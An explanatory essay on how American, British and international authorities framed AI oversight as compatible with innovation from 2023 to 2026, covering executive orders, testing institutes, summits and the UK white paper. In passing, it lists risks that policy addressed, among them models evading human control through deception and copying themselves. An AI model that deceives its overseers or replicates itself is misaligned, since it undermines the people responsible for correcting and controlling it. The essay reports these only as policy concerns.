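# How Governments Presented AI Safety as Compatible with Innovation, 2023 to 2026

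## What counts as a framing, and when one has taken hold

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union began to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems while promising not to hold back the companies that build them. Their aims included AI safety, which means preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents and models acting against their developers' intentions. They also included AI security, which means protecting against hostile actors who misuse, attack or steal AI systems, although governments often use the term more broadly. Because these governments also wanted investment, new products and a lead over their rivals, presidents, ministers and legislators described oversight in reassuring terms such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", "pro-innovation", "transparency", "security" and "one national standard".

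Governments were speaking to an audience that often assumed safety and innovation to be opposites. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI's place in society, describes mainstream debate as "a zero-sum game in which safety necessarily sacrifices innovation or vice versa". People on both sides of the debate argue this way. Companies warn that compliance costs will drive development to countries with fewer rules. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned that a European Commission proposal to loosen digital rules would "let loose unsafe AI systems". To use an innovation-compatible framing is to deny this trade-off, or at least play down its size, by presenting AI safety measures as helping innovation or not slowing it.

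### One test, three descriptions

The usual definition of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem and its remedy. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

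Entman illustrated framing with its best-known demonstration, an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people that a disease would kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain one, in which 400 would die. The two descriptions were arithmetically identical, but framings of policy are less strictly equivalent. Two names for an AI test may lead testers to look for different risks, so changing the name can begin to change the test.

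One example is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders, here mostly governments, examine a model before its public release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), obtained early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the work as finding safety risks and ways to reduce them. By May 2026 the office had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it obtained the same kind of access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* now called this national security testing and described the office as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government".

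The same practice is described in three ways, each with its own problem and solution. As a safety check, it addresses the risk that a model may do harm because its developers do not fully understand it, and the solution is to fix the model before release. As a security review, it addresses threats from outside the company, such as hackers, terrorists and rival states, and the government needs to learn what the model would let them do, in a classified setting if necessary. As a service to industry, it addresses the burden on companies of dealing with many agencies and unpredictable demands, and the solution is a single office that runs tests with them and helps them write voluntary standards.

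Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the office's new name, CAISI, directed it towards "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include American models acting against their developers' intentions. The statement does not forbid CAISI to study such models, but a director with a limited budget would have reason to fund work on the listed risks first.

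### Trust, low cost and security

Innovation-compatible framings rest on three claims, which officials often run together.

The trust claim is that people and firms hold back from AI they distrust, so safety work speeds adoption. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, made a strong version of it when she announced the 2024 agreements: "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." The trust claim is about how buyers behave, and it fails if people adopt AI whether or not anyone has tested it, or if buyers don't find out how the tests went.

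The low-cost claim is more modest. Its proponents accept that safety rules are a burden and promise to keep them light, usually by asking for disclosure or setting broad principles and leaving technical choices to companies. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Once officials argue this way, the dispute is about quantities such as days of delay, and nobody has to show that testing helps innovation.

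Officials who make the security claim say that a measure is really about defending the country or outcompeting its rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds this claim in Order 14409, which describes AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. A politician who has spent years opposing "AI safety regulation" can support a security measure without retracting anything, but the security claim covers a narrower range of harms.

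The claims can conflict. Trust depends on published results, since a hospital choosing software learns nothing from a secret one, while security often calls for secrecy. Under Order 14409, agencies were to measure models' cyber capabilities through a classified process. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Such testing may do a good deal for national defence, but it gives outside buyers very little information.

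Low cost also conflicts with trust, because the promise that costs a company least is one that nobody checks. In September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to bring in independent external auditors, but by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

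The security and low-cost framings clashed in Lutnick's 2025 statement. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), an analyst writing the day after, called the language somewhat contradictory. The two sentences are consistent if Lutnick objected only to rules that used security as a pretext and meant to keep the genuine ones, but he did not say how to tell them apart.

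### Judging whether a framing took hold

A phrase can appear in every speech for a year and leave nothing behind. Four questions help to separate that case from a lasting one:

- Is the wording in official texts, such as laws, orders or summit declarations?
- Does an institution carry it, with staff, money and a mandate?
- Does it create an enforceable duty, one to which a court or regulator can hold a company?
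- Did it outlast the people who introduced it, or spread to other governments?

Official wording can matter. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame gains great power once it becomes a standard term, because anyone who uses a different term risks sounding uninformed. But Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

Governments can also change their terminology easily, and an instruction about agencies' vocabulary puts no duty on any developer. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. "Super Intelligence" became the preferred term in federal documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Within two weeks CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing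 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Informed observers can also read the same change of wording in opposite ways. When the US AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name in June 2025, a second article by Carvao (2025) treated this as a sign of a deeper shift in national priorities, away from long-term risk and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* published a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Budgets, staffing and published work are better evidence than the name, which cannot settle who was right. By November 2026 the office looked weak on all three. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and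 found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

The four questions can point to different conclusions about the same framing. "AI safety" had official texts and an institution behind it in Washington from 2023. It created few duties in the 2024 testing agreements, which were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The name then disappeared within five months of a change of president, but the government kept its early access to models and extended it to more companies under the heading of national security. Judging whether a framing has taken hold therefore requires tracking what governments do as well as the terms they use.

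### Legal and technical terms

Whether a framing creates a duty depends largely on the legal form that officials give it. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Such an order can reach private companies only through powers the president already holds, or by inviting them to cooperate. A president can issue or revoke one quickly. Trump revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden, on his first day back in office. A statute, which a legislature enacts, can oblige companies directly, with penalties, and stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

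A voluntary commitment is a public promise that companies are not legally required to keep. One example is the September 2026 accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its signers acknowledged that it might make sense to write its steps into law later.

The rule companies fear most is licensing, under which nobody may develop or release a model without government permission. Trump's Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing, a good indication of how much the word alarms developers.

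Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters because American states, especially California, have passed their own AI laws while Congress has struggled to agree on one. Trump signed an order on preemption in December 2025, and his June 2026 order built on it, according to *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a client guide from the law firm Lathrop GPM. A president can tell federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but an order does not cancel those laws by itself, and broad preemption requires a statute.

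A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers often define it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Biden's 2023 order and California's 2025 law both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed such a threshold, but compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Under Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. This assessment reflects the actual danger more closely than compute does, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

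### Timeline, March 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | UK | The government publishes its white paper on "pro-innovation" AI regulation |
| 21 July 2023 | US | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | US | Biden signs the order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK | The first AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park |
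| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 29 August 2024 | US | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | US | Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
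| 10–11 February 2025 | France | The AI Action Summit meets in Paris; the US and UK decline to sign its declaration |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | The government renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI |
| 1 July 2025 | US | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws |
| 23 July 2025 | US | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
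| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen and delay parts of the AI Act |
| December 2025 | US | Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws |
| February 2026 | India | The AI Impact Summit meets in New Delhi |
| 5 May 2026 | US | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
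| 2 June 2026 | US | Trump signs Order 14409 on AI "innovation and security" |
| 3 August 2026 | US | The White House announces a finished voluntary testing framework but does not publish it |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Trump and technology executives sign the voluntary accord on frontier AI |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Trump orders agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" |
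| 12 October 2026 | US | Reuters relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move to the White House |
| 8 November 2026 | US | ABC News carries a report that CAISSI lacks a permanent head and has stopped publishing its research |

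## "Safe, secure and trustworthy" in the 2023 US executive order

"Trustworthy" was in international use before the Biden administration took it up. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal commentary from the American Society of International Law, lists principles for "trustworthy AI" that the Group of 20 governments adopted in 2019. At their May 2023 meeting in Hiroshima, leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies called for technical standards for trustworthy AI, according to Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023). Two months later, American officials added "safe" and "secure" before the word when they published a set of promises by AI companies.

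### The company commitments of July 2023

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) groups them under three principles: "safety, security, and trust". Safety meant testing models before release, letting outsiders test them and publishing the results. Security meant protecting models from hackers and disloyal staff. Trust included labelling AI-generated images and sound, avoiding discrimination, protecting privacy and children, and using AI against cancer and climate change.

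Officials sorted eight commitments under these headings. In the first, companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws. The risks they agreed to test for included help with weapons development, hacking ability, self-copying and bias. In the eighth, they agreed to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to address society's greatest challenges. Officials thus classed building more powerful AI, which the companies were already doing, as a way to earn trust.

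The commitments were also narrow. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company could keep its red-teaming commitment without testing any product it was already selling. Associated Press reporters noted in Fortune (2023) that the companies had not settled who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the Washington think tank's director of studies, called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

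White House officials also called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House fact sheet for the occasion, promised that an executive order would follow. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

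### Safety beside innovation in Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and reused the July title. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". A few lines later, it states that realising AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks", and the framing depends on this claim. Someone who accepts it will see safety work as a condition of getting the benefits, and will be less inclined to ask how much safety work reduces them.

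The order sets out eight principles. AI must be safe and secure. The government should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. It should also manage its own use of AI and lead internationally. The order defines 33 terms, including "omics" and "self-healing network", but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". It left much of the work of defining those three to NIST, which had 270 days to write guidelines for developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems".

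The order's provisions for innovation were substantial. Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI specialists. Homeland Security also had to modernise immigration rules for skilled workers and start-up founders. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers, and had to set up at least four research institutes in addition to the 25 it was already funding. The Department of Energy was to start a programme that aimed to train 500 new researchers by 2025, and the patent office was to explain who counts as the inventor when AI helps with an invention.

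Biden wanted innovation to include small developers, and he named dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as a risk to their ability to compete. He told agencies to use their powers against unlawful collusion and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules. Some of the pro-innovation provisions were therefore as unwelcome to the largest companies as the safety provisions. Biden saw both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks in models whose weights (the numbers that determine their outputs) anyone can download. He ordered a public consultation and a report on these models but did not restrict them.

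The White House gave safety more prominence in its publicity than in the order itself. Its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with "the most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI's risks and places innovation sixth, whereas the order lists it second among eight principles. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, instead described an attempt to balance the needs of technology companies with national security and consumer rights.

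### What developers had to report

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. Its main duty on companies was in section 4.2, and it worked in stages.

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it to users with safeguards.

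Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, so Biden told the secretary of commerce to set and update technical thresholds, and he set interim thresholds based on computing power.

| Who had to report | Interim threshold | What they had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights, red-team results |
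| Developer of a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training | The same |
| Owner of a large computing cluster | One data centre, networking above 100 gigabits per second, capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Existence, location and total computing power |
| US cloud provider with a foreign customer (under rules still to be proposed) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |

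A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum. By asking about clusters as well as models, the government could learn who was able to train a model of this size before anyone did.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring the reports from developers and cluster owners. Developers had to report both planned and ongoing training, and keep the reports current. Once NIST had issued guidance on red-teaming, developers also had to report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

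Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, for authority over developers. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he compared this use of the law to wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. The choice shaped the wording of Section 4.2, which presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. The order's main duty thus had a legal basis in security, although its title appealed to trust. The cloud rules relied instead on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

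Section 4.2 did not require a developer to obtain permission, or to pass any test, before releasing a model. Biden described a stricter rule, saying that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used", and would share "rigorous independent test results". A report carried by Good Morning America went further and said that the government could force a company to improve a product or abandon a project after a worrying assessment. Biden overstated the burden of his order, though a president who wanted to calm fears about innovation might have been expected to understate it. This made it easier for his opponents to call a reporting rule government control.

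### The trust argument and the case against it

Biden's version of the trust claim has three premises: people adopt technology they trust, they trust it when it has safeguards, and government can supply them. If all three hold, oversight leads to wider use of AI and strengthens American leadership. At the signing, he said that "we need to govern this technology" to realise AI's promise and avoid its risks, and that he saw no way around it.

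The companies had accepted a commercial version of the first premise in July, when they agreed that thorough red-teaming is essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence. But Biden's speech contained a counterexample. He complained that AI makes social media more addictive and puts teenagers' mental health at risk, which implies that people keep using products that harm them. The order mentions Americans who "increasingly use, interact with, or purchase AI", and they were doing so before any of its safeguards took effect. Distrust probably deters hospitals and banks, which must answer for a bad purchase, but it seems less likely to deter someone trying a free chatbot.

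It is also disputable whether trust depends on new safeguards. Biden insisted that it does on civil rights, saying that companies must answer to standards against discrimination and that "only then can Americans trust AI" to advance equality. But people also come to trust products through experience, a maker's reputation and ordinary law, and the order reminds companies that existing consumer protection law already covers AI. Besides, the reports under section 4.2 went to the government. The public could look to the reports that companies had promised in July, but companies could omit findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

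Trump's replacement order, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". People who share that worry see federal guidance on bias and equity as a social agenda, so measures meant to earn the trust of some Americans could lose the trust of others. More testing would not settle this, because the two groups disagree about what a fair output is.

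Biden had promised to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing" its benefits, and Trump mainly attacked the idea that government could do this. In Order 14179, he called existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), was harsher, describing Biden's order as "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead.

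Neither document names a product that the order delayed or gives a figure for its costs. "Onerous" is hard to defend as a description of section 4.2, because the reporting duty applied only to the very largest training runs and computing clusters, and a careful developer would have held much of the information anyway.

A better argument concerns where the order was heading. The secretary of commerce could change the thresholds. Biden had told officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and had asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that might help to create weapons. A company planning its investments for the next ten years would reasonably consider likely rules as well as those in force. It might also doubt whether the government knew how to test for safety. The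 July text describes evaluating models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the first reports were due about six months before NIST's guidance on red-teaming.

The two administrations were closer on trust than their language suggests. In its fact sheet, the Trump administration praised guidance from his first term, in 2020, for helping to "foster public trust in this critical technology" when federal agencies use it. The administrations disagreed on whether private developers should have duties to the government and on how to judge success. Biden had written that leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and includes building safeguards, a qualification that does not appear in Trump's order.

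### The G7 and the United Nations

In July 2023 the White House had said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed such a code, along with a shorter set of guiding principles. Both came out of the Hiroshima Process, the talks on AI named after that year's summit. With the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 aimed to encourage "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI around the world. The *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*, which the G7 agreed in December, has the same aim and combines these texts with an analysis of risks and plans for joint projects.

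The code lists eleven voluntary actions, and parts of it follow the American commitments almost word for word. Both texts ask companies to consider whether a model could lower barriers to making weapons, copy itself, or control physical systems. Both recommend prizes for people who report weaknesses, and both compare protecting model weights to protecting a company's most valuable trade secrets. The G7 added threats to democratic values, the risk of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, and protections for personal data and intellectual property. It left each government free to apply the actions in its own way and promised to develop tools to monitor whether companies follow them.

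The phrase reached its widest audience at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The draft had 55 sponsors when it was circulated ten days earlier and ended with more than 120. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, this was the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and its key phrase comes from Biden's order.

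Diplomats won that support by changing what the phrase covered. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines the phrase, which Biden's drafters had not done. It limits the phrase to non-military systems and describes them as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. The definition doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, which were central to the American reporting duty. Much of the resolution deals with developing countries' access to technology, training and finance.

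Biden had argued that safeguards would build trust and that trust would lead to adoption, whereas the UN text connects safe AI directly to development. It states that safe systems can speed up progress on the UN's development goals and that badly designed or malicious ones can hold it back. The Assembly also stressed that the standard must "promote, not hinder, digital transformation", an assurance to poorer countries that nobody would use safety as a reason to keep AI from them.

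Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said that all 193 members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". That overstates the resolution, which creates no rules and starts no process for drafting a treaty. But it did make the vocabulary of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI acceptable to governments that agree on little else. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity, and the United States supported it.

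### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Trump revoked Order 14110 without giving a reason related to AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on 20 January 2025, lists 78 measures to be cancelled. Biden's AI order is 59th, between an order about COVID vaccination of federal workers and one about sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The introduction attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules. The argument about AI came three days later, in Order 14179. The fact sheet attributes the revocation to that later order, but Trump's letter to Congress in March, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that Order 14148 had already revoked Order 14110.

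In *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, a supportive article for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Grant presented the revocation as the fulfilment of a campaign pledge. The new vocabulary was established by July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan proposed to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", as Time reported.

The revocation ended the eight principles, the deadlines agencies had not yet met and, most importantly, the instruction to collect reports from developers. That instruction had been in force for less than fifteen months, and Trump's voluntary testing scheme of 2026 did not restore it.

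Actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order did not lapse automatically. In Order 14179, Trump told three advisers to review them all, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy AI and manage its risks, which the trade publication Government Technology described as an effort to remove barriers to American leadership. Agencies would therefore still have rules for their own use of AI, but the rules would be different. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks was also still in effect, as Trump told Congress, so the legal basis for the cloud rules remained even though the instruction to propose them was gone.

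Other parts had never depended on the order. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, was already in place when Biden cited it. The Commerce Department's testing institute continued under new names, and California's legislators kept the compute threshold in their 2025 law. The commitments companies made in July 2023 stayed in effect on their own terms because a president cannot revoke companies' promises, though each company still judged for itself whether it was keeping them.

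The wording remained in place abroad after the United States revoked Biden's order, even though the country refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration three weeks later. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, marks the order "now defunct" but lists both the G7 code and the UN resolution as enacted. Neither the code nor the resolution gives a government the power to demand a report from a developer.

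## "Pro-innovation" regulation in the United Kingdom

On 29 March 2023, seven months before Biden signed his order, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a document that sets out policy before any law). The government's reassuring word was "pro-innovation", which the paper defines as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation".

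The government drew on its own 2022 policy paper and on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, who warned that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation. Leaving the European Union also made the term "pro-innovation" politically useful. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the 2023 white paper that Britain was now free to choose rules that would make it an "AI superpower". The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time.

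### Three objectives and five principles

The white paper's objectives were growth, public trust and international leadership. On trust, ministers argued much as Biden later did. On growth, they argued that clear regulation would help innovation by making the rules predictable. Companies had complained that several regulators could apply conflicting rules to one product, and that small firms lacked the time and money to keep up. That argument favours government action, so it fits poorly with the decision to pass no law.

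Ministers acknowledged that "a pro-innovation approach to regulation involves tolerating a certain degree of risk." They wanted regulators to consider the harm from not using AI, for example in health care, as well as the harm from using it badly.

The five principles were:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
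- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, where the risk justifies it, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI should not discriminate unlawfully, undermine legal rights or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

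Ministers gave the principles no statutory force because they feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation and quickly become outdated. They also wanted to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. A clothes shop's chatbot, for example, needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis, so a single rule for chatbots would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The government declined to create a new AI regulator because existing regulators knew their sectors.

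Those regulators were to apply the principles within their existing powers and publish guidance on how to comply, jointly where a business answers to several of them. Central government would keep a register of AI risks and check whether regulation was slowing innovation. It would also set up a "sandbox", in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. The financial regulator's earlier sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and got them to market an estimated 40 percent faster.

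The UK government expected to add one legal duty "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to show "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to take the principles into account but could still conclude that their sector needed no action. The change would place no new duty on companies, and ministers promised to drop it if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

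### A hiring tool under the scheme

The white paper includes a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The software might reject a qualified woman because employers rarely hired women for similar jobs in the past. Different regulators can act depending on what went wrong.

| Problem | Regulator | Basis for action |
|---|---|---|
| The software discriminates against women | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Act 2010 |
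| It handles applicants' data unfairly, or rejects people with no human involved | Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law |
| The company breaks the rules for recruitment agencies | Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate | Employment agency law |
| The fault lies in a general-purpose language model that the company bought in | No single regulator | None specific to the model's developer |

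All the laws in the table existed before the white paper. The scheme would add joint guidance, which might cover what the company should disclose to applicants and how it should vet its suppliers, measure bias and handle complaints. This would help a company that wants to comply, but the rejected applicant would gain much less, because the government stated that its approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

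In the last row, the equality regulator can pursue the recruiter for its use of the model, but the recruiter may be unable to fix a model that another company trained. A bank and a hospital may be using the same model under different regulators. Ministers acknowledged that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product adapted from it, and that language models were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit. A regulator of hiring or banking also has no obvious reason to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

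Ministers still thought it "premature" to act on these models, and worried that holding developers responsible for every later use would hamper innovation. But they suggested tracking the computing power used in training, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. Biden imposed such a duty in October, but Britain did not.

### "Pro-innovation and pro-safety"

The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), the official record of the white paper consultation, reports 409 responses. By the time ministers replied, on 6 February 2024, Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit and founded an AI Safety Institute. They now called the approach "pro-innovation and pro-safety". They kept the five principles, still without statutory force, and offered regulators £10 million to build expertise.

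The main change concerned the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers now accepted that these models could fall into gaps between regulators' remits and that voluntary promises might not be enough, and they made an initial case for binding duties on the few companies that develop them. However, they imposed no such duties and set no date for legislation, saying they would legislate only once they understood the risks better and had found voluntary measures inadequate.

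A House of Lords committee complained that month that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should rebalance towards opportunity, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. It also wanted some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, so it evidently saw enforcement as compatible with opportunity.

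In May 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). According to Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name the companies responsible, a sanction that requires no legislation. The committee also thought the £10 million for regulators was far too little compared with what leading developers earned in Britain.

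### Labour's promised law and the Opportunities Action Plan

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim on 17 July but named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that a bill would come in 2025 and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By the middle of 2025 ministers were instead considering a broader bill that would also deal with copyright and AI training, but they had not introduced one by the end of the year.

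Ministers moved much faster on growth. On 13 January 2025 they published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. It has 50 recommendations, mostly on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. One was to create "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to electricity. Clifford treated the existing pro-innovation approach as an advantage over more heavily regulated countries and advised ministers to preserve it. He also recommended that regulators report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI. This was a marked change in what regulators would have to account for, because the Conservatives had planned to make them heed principles that included fairness and redress.

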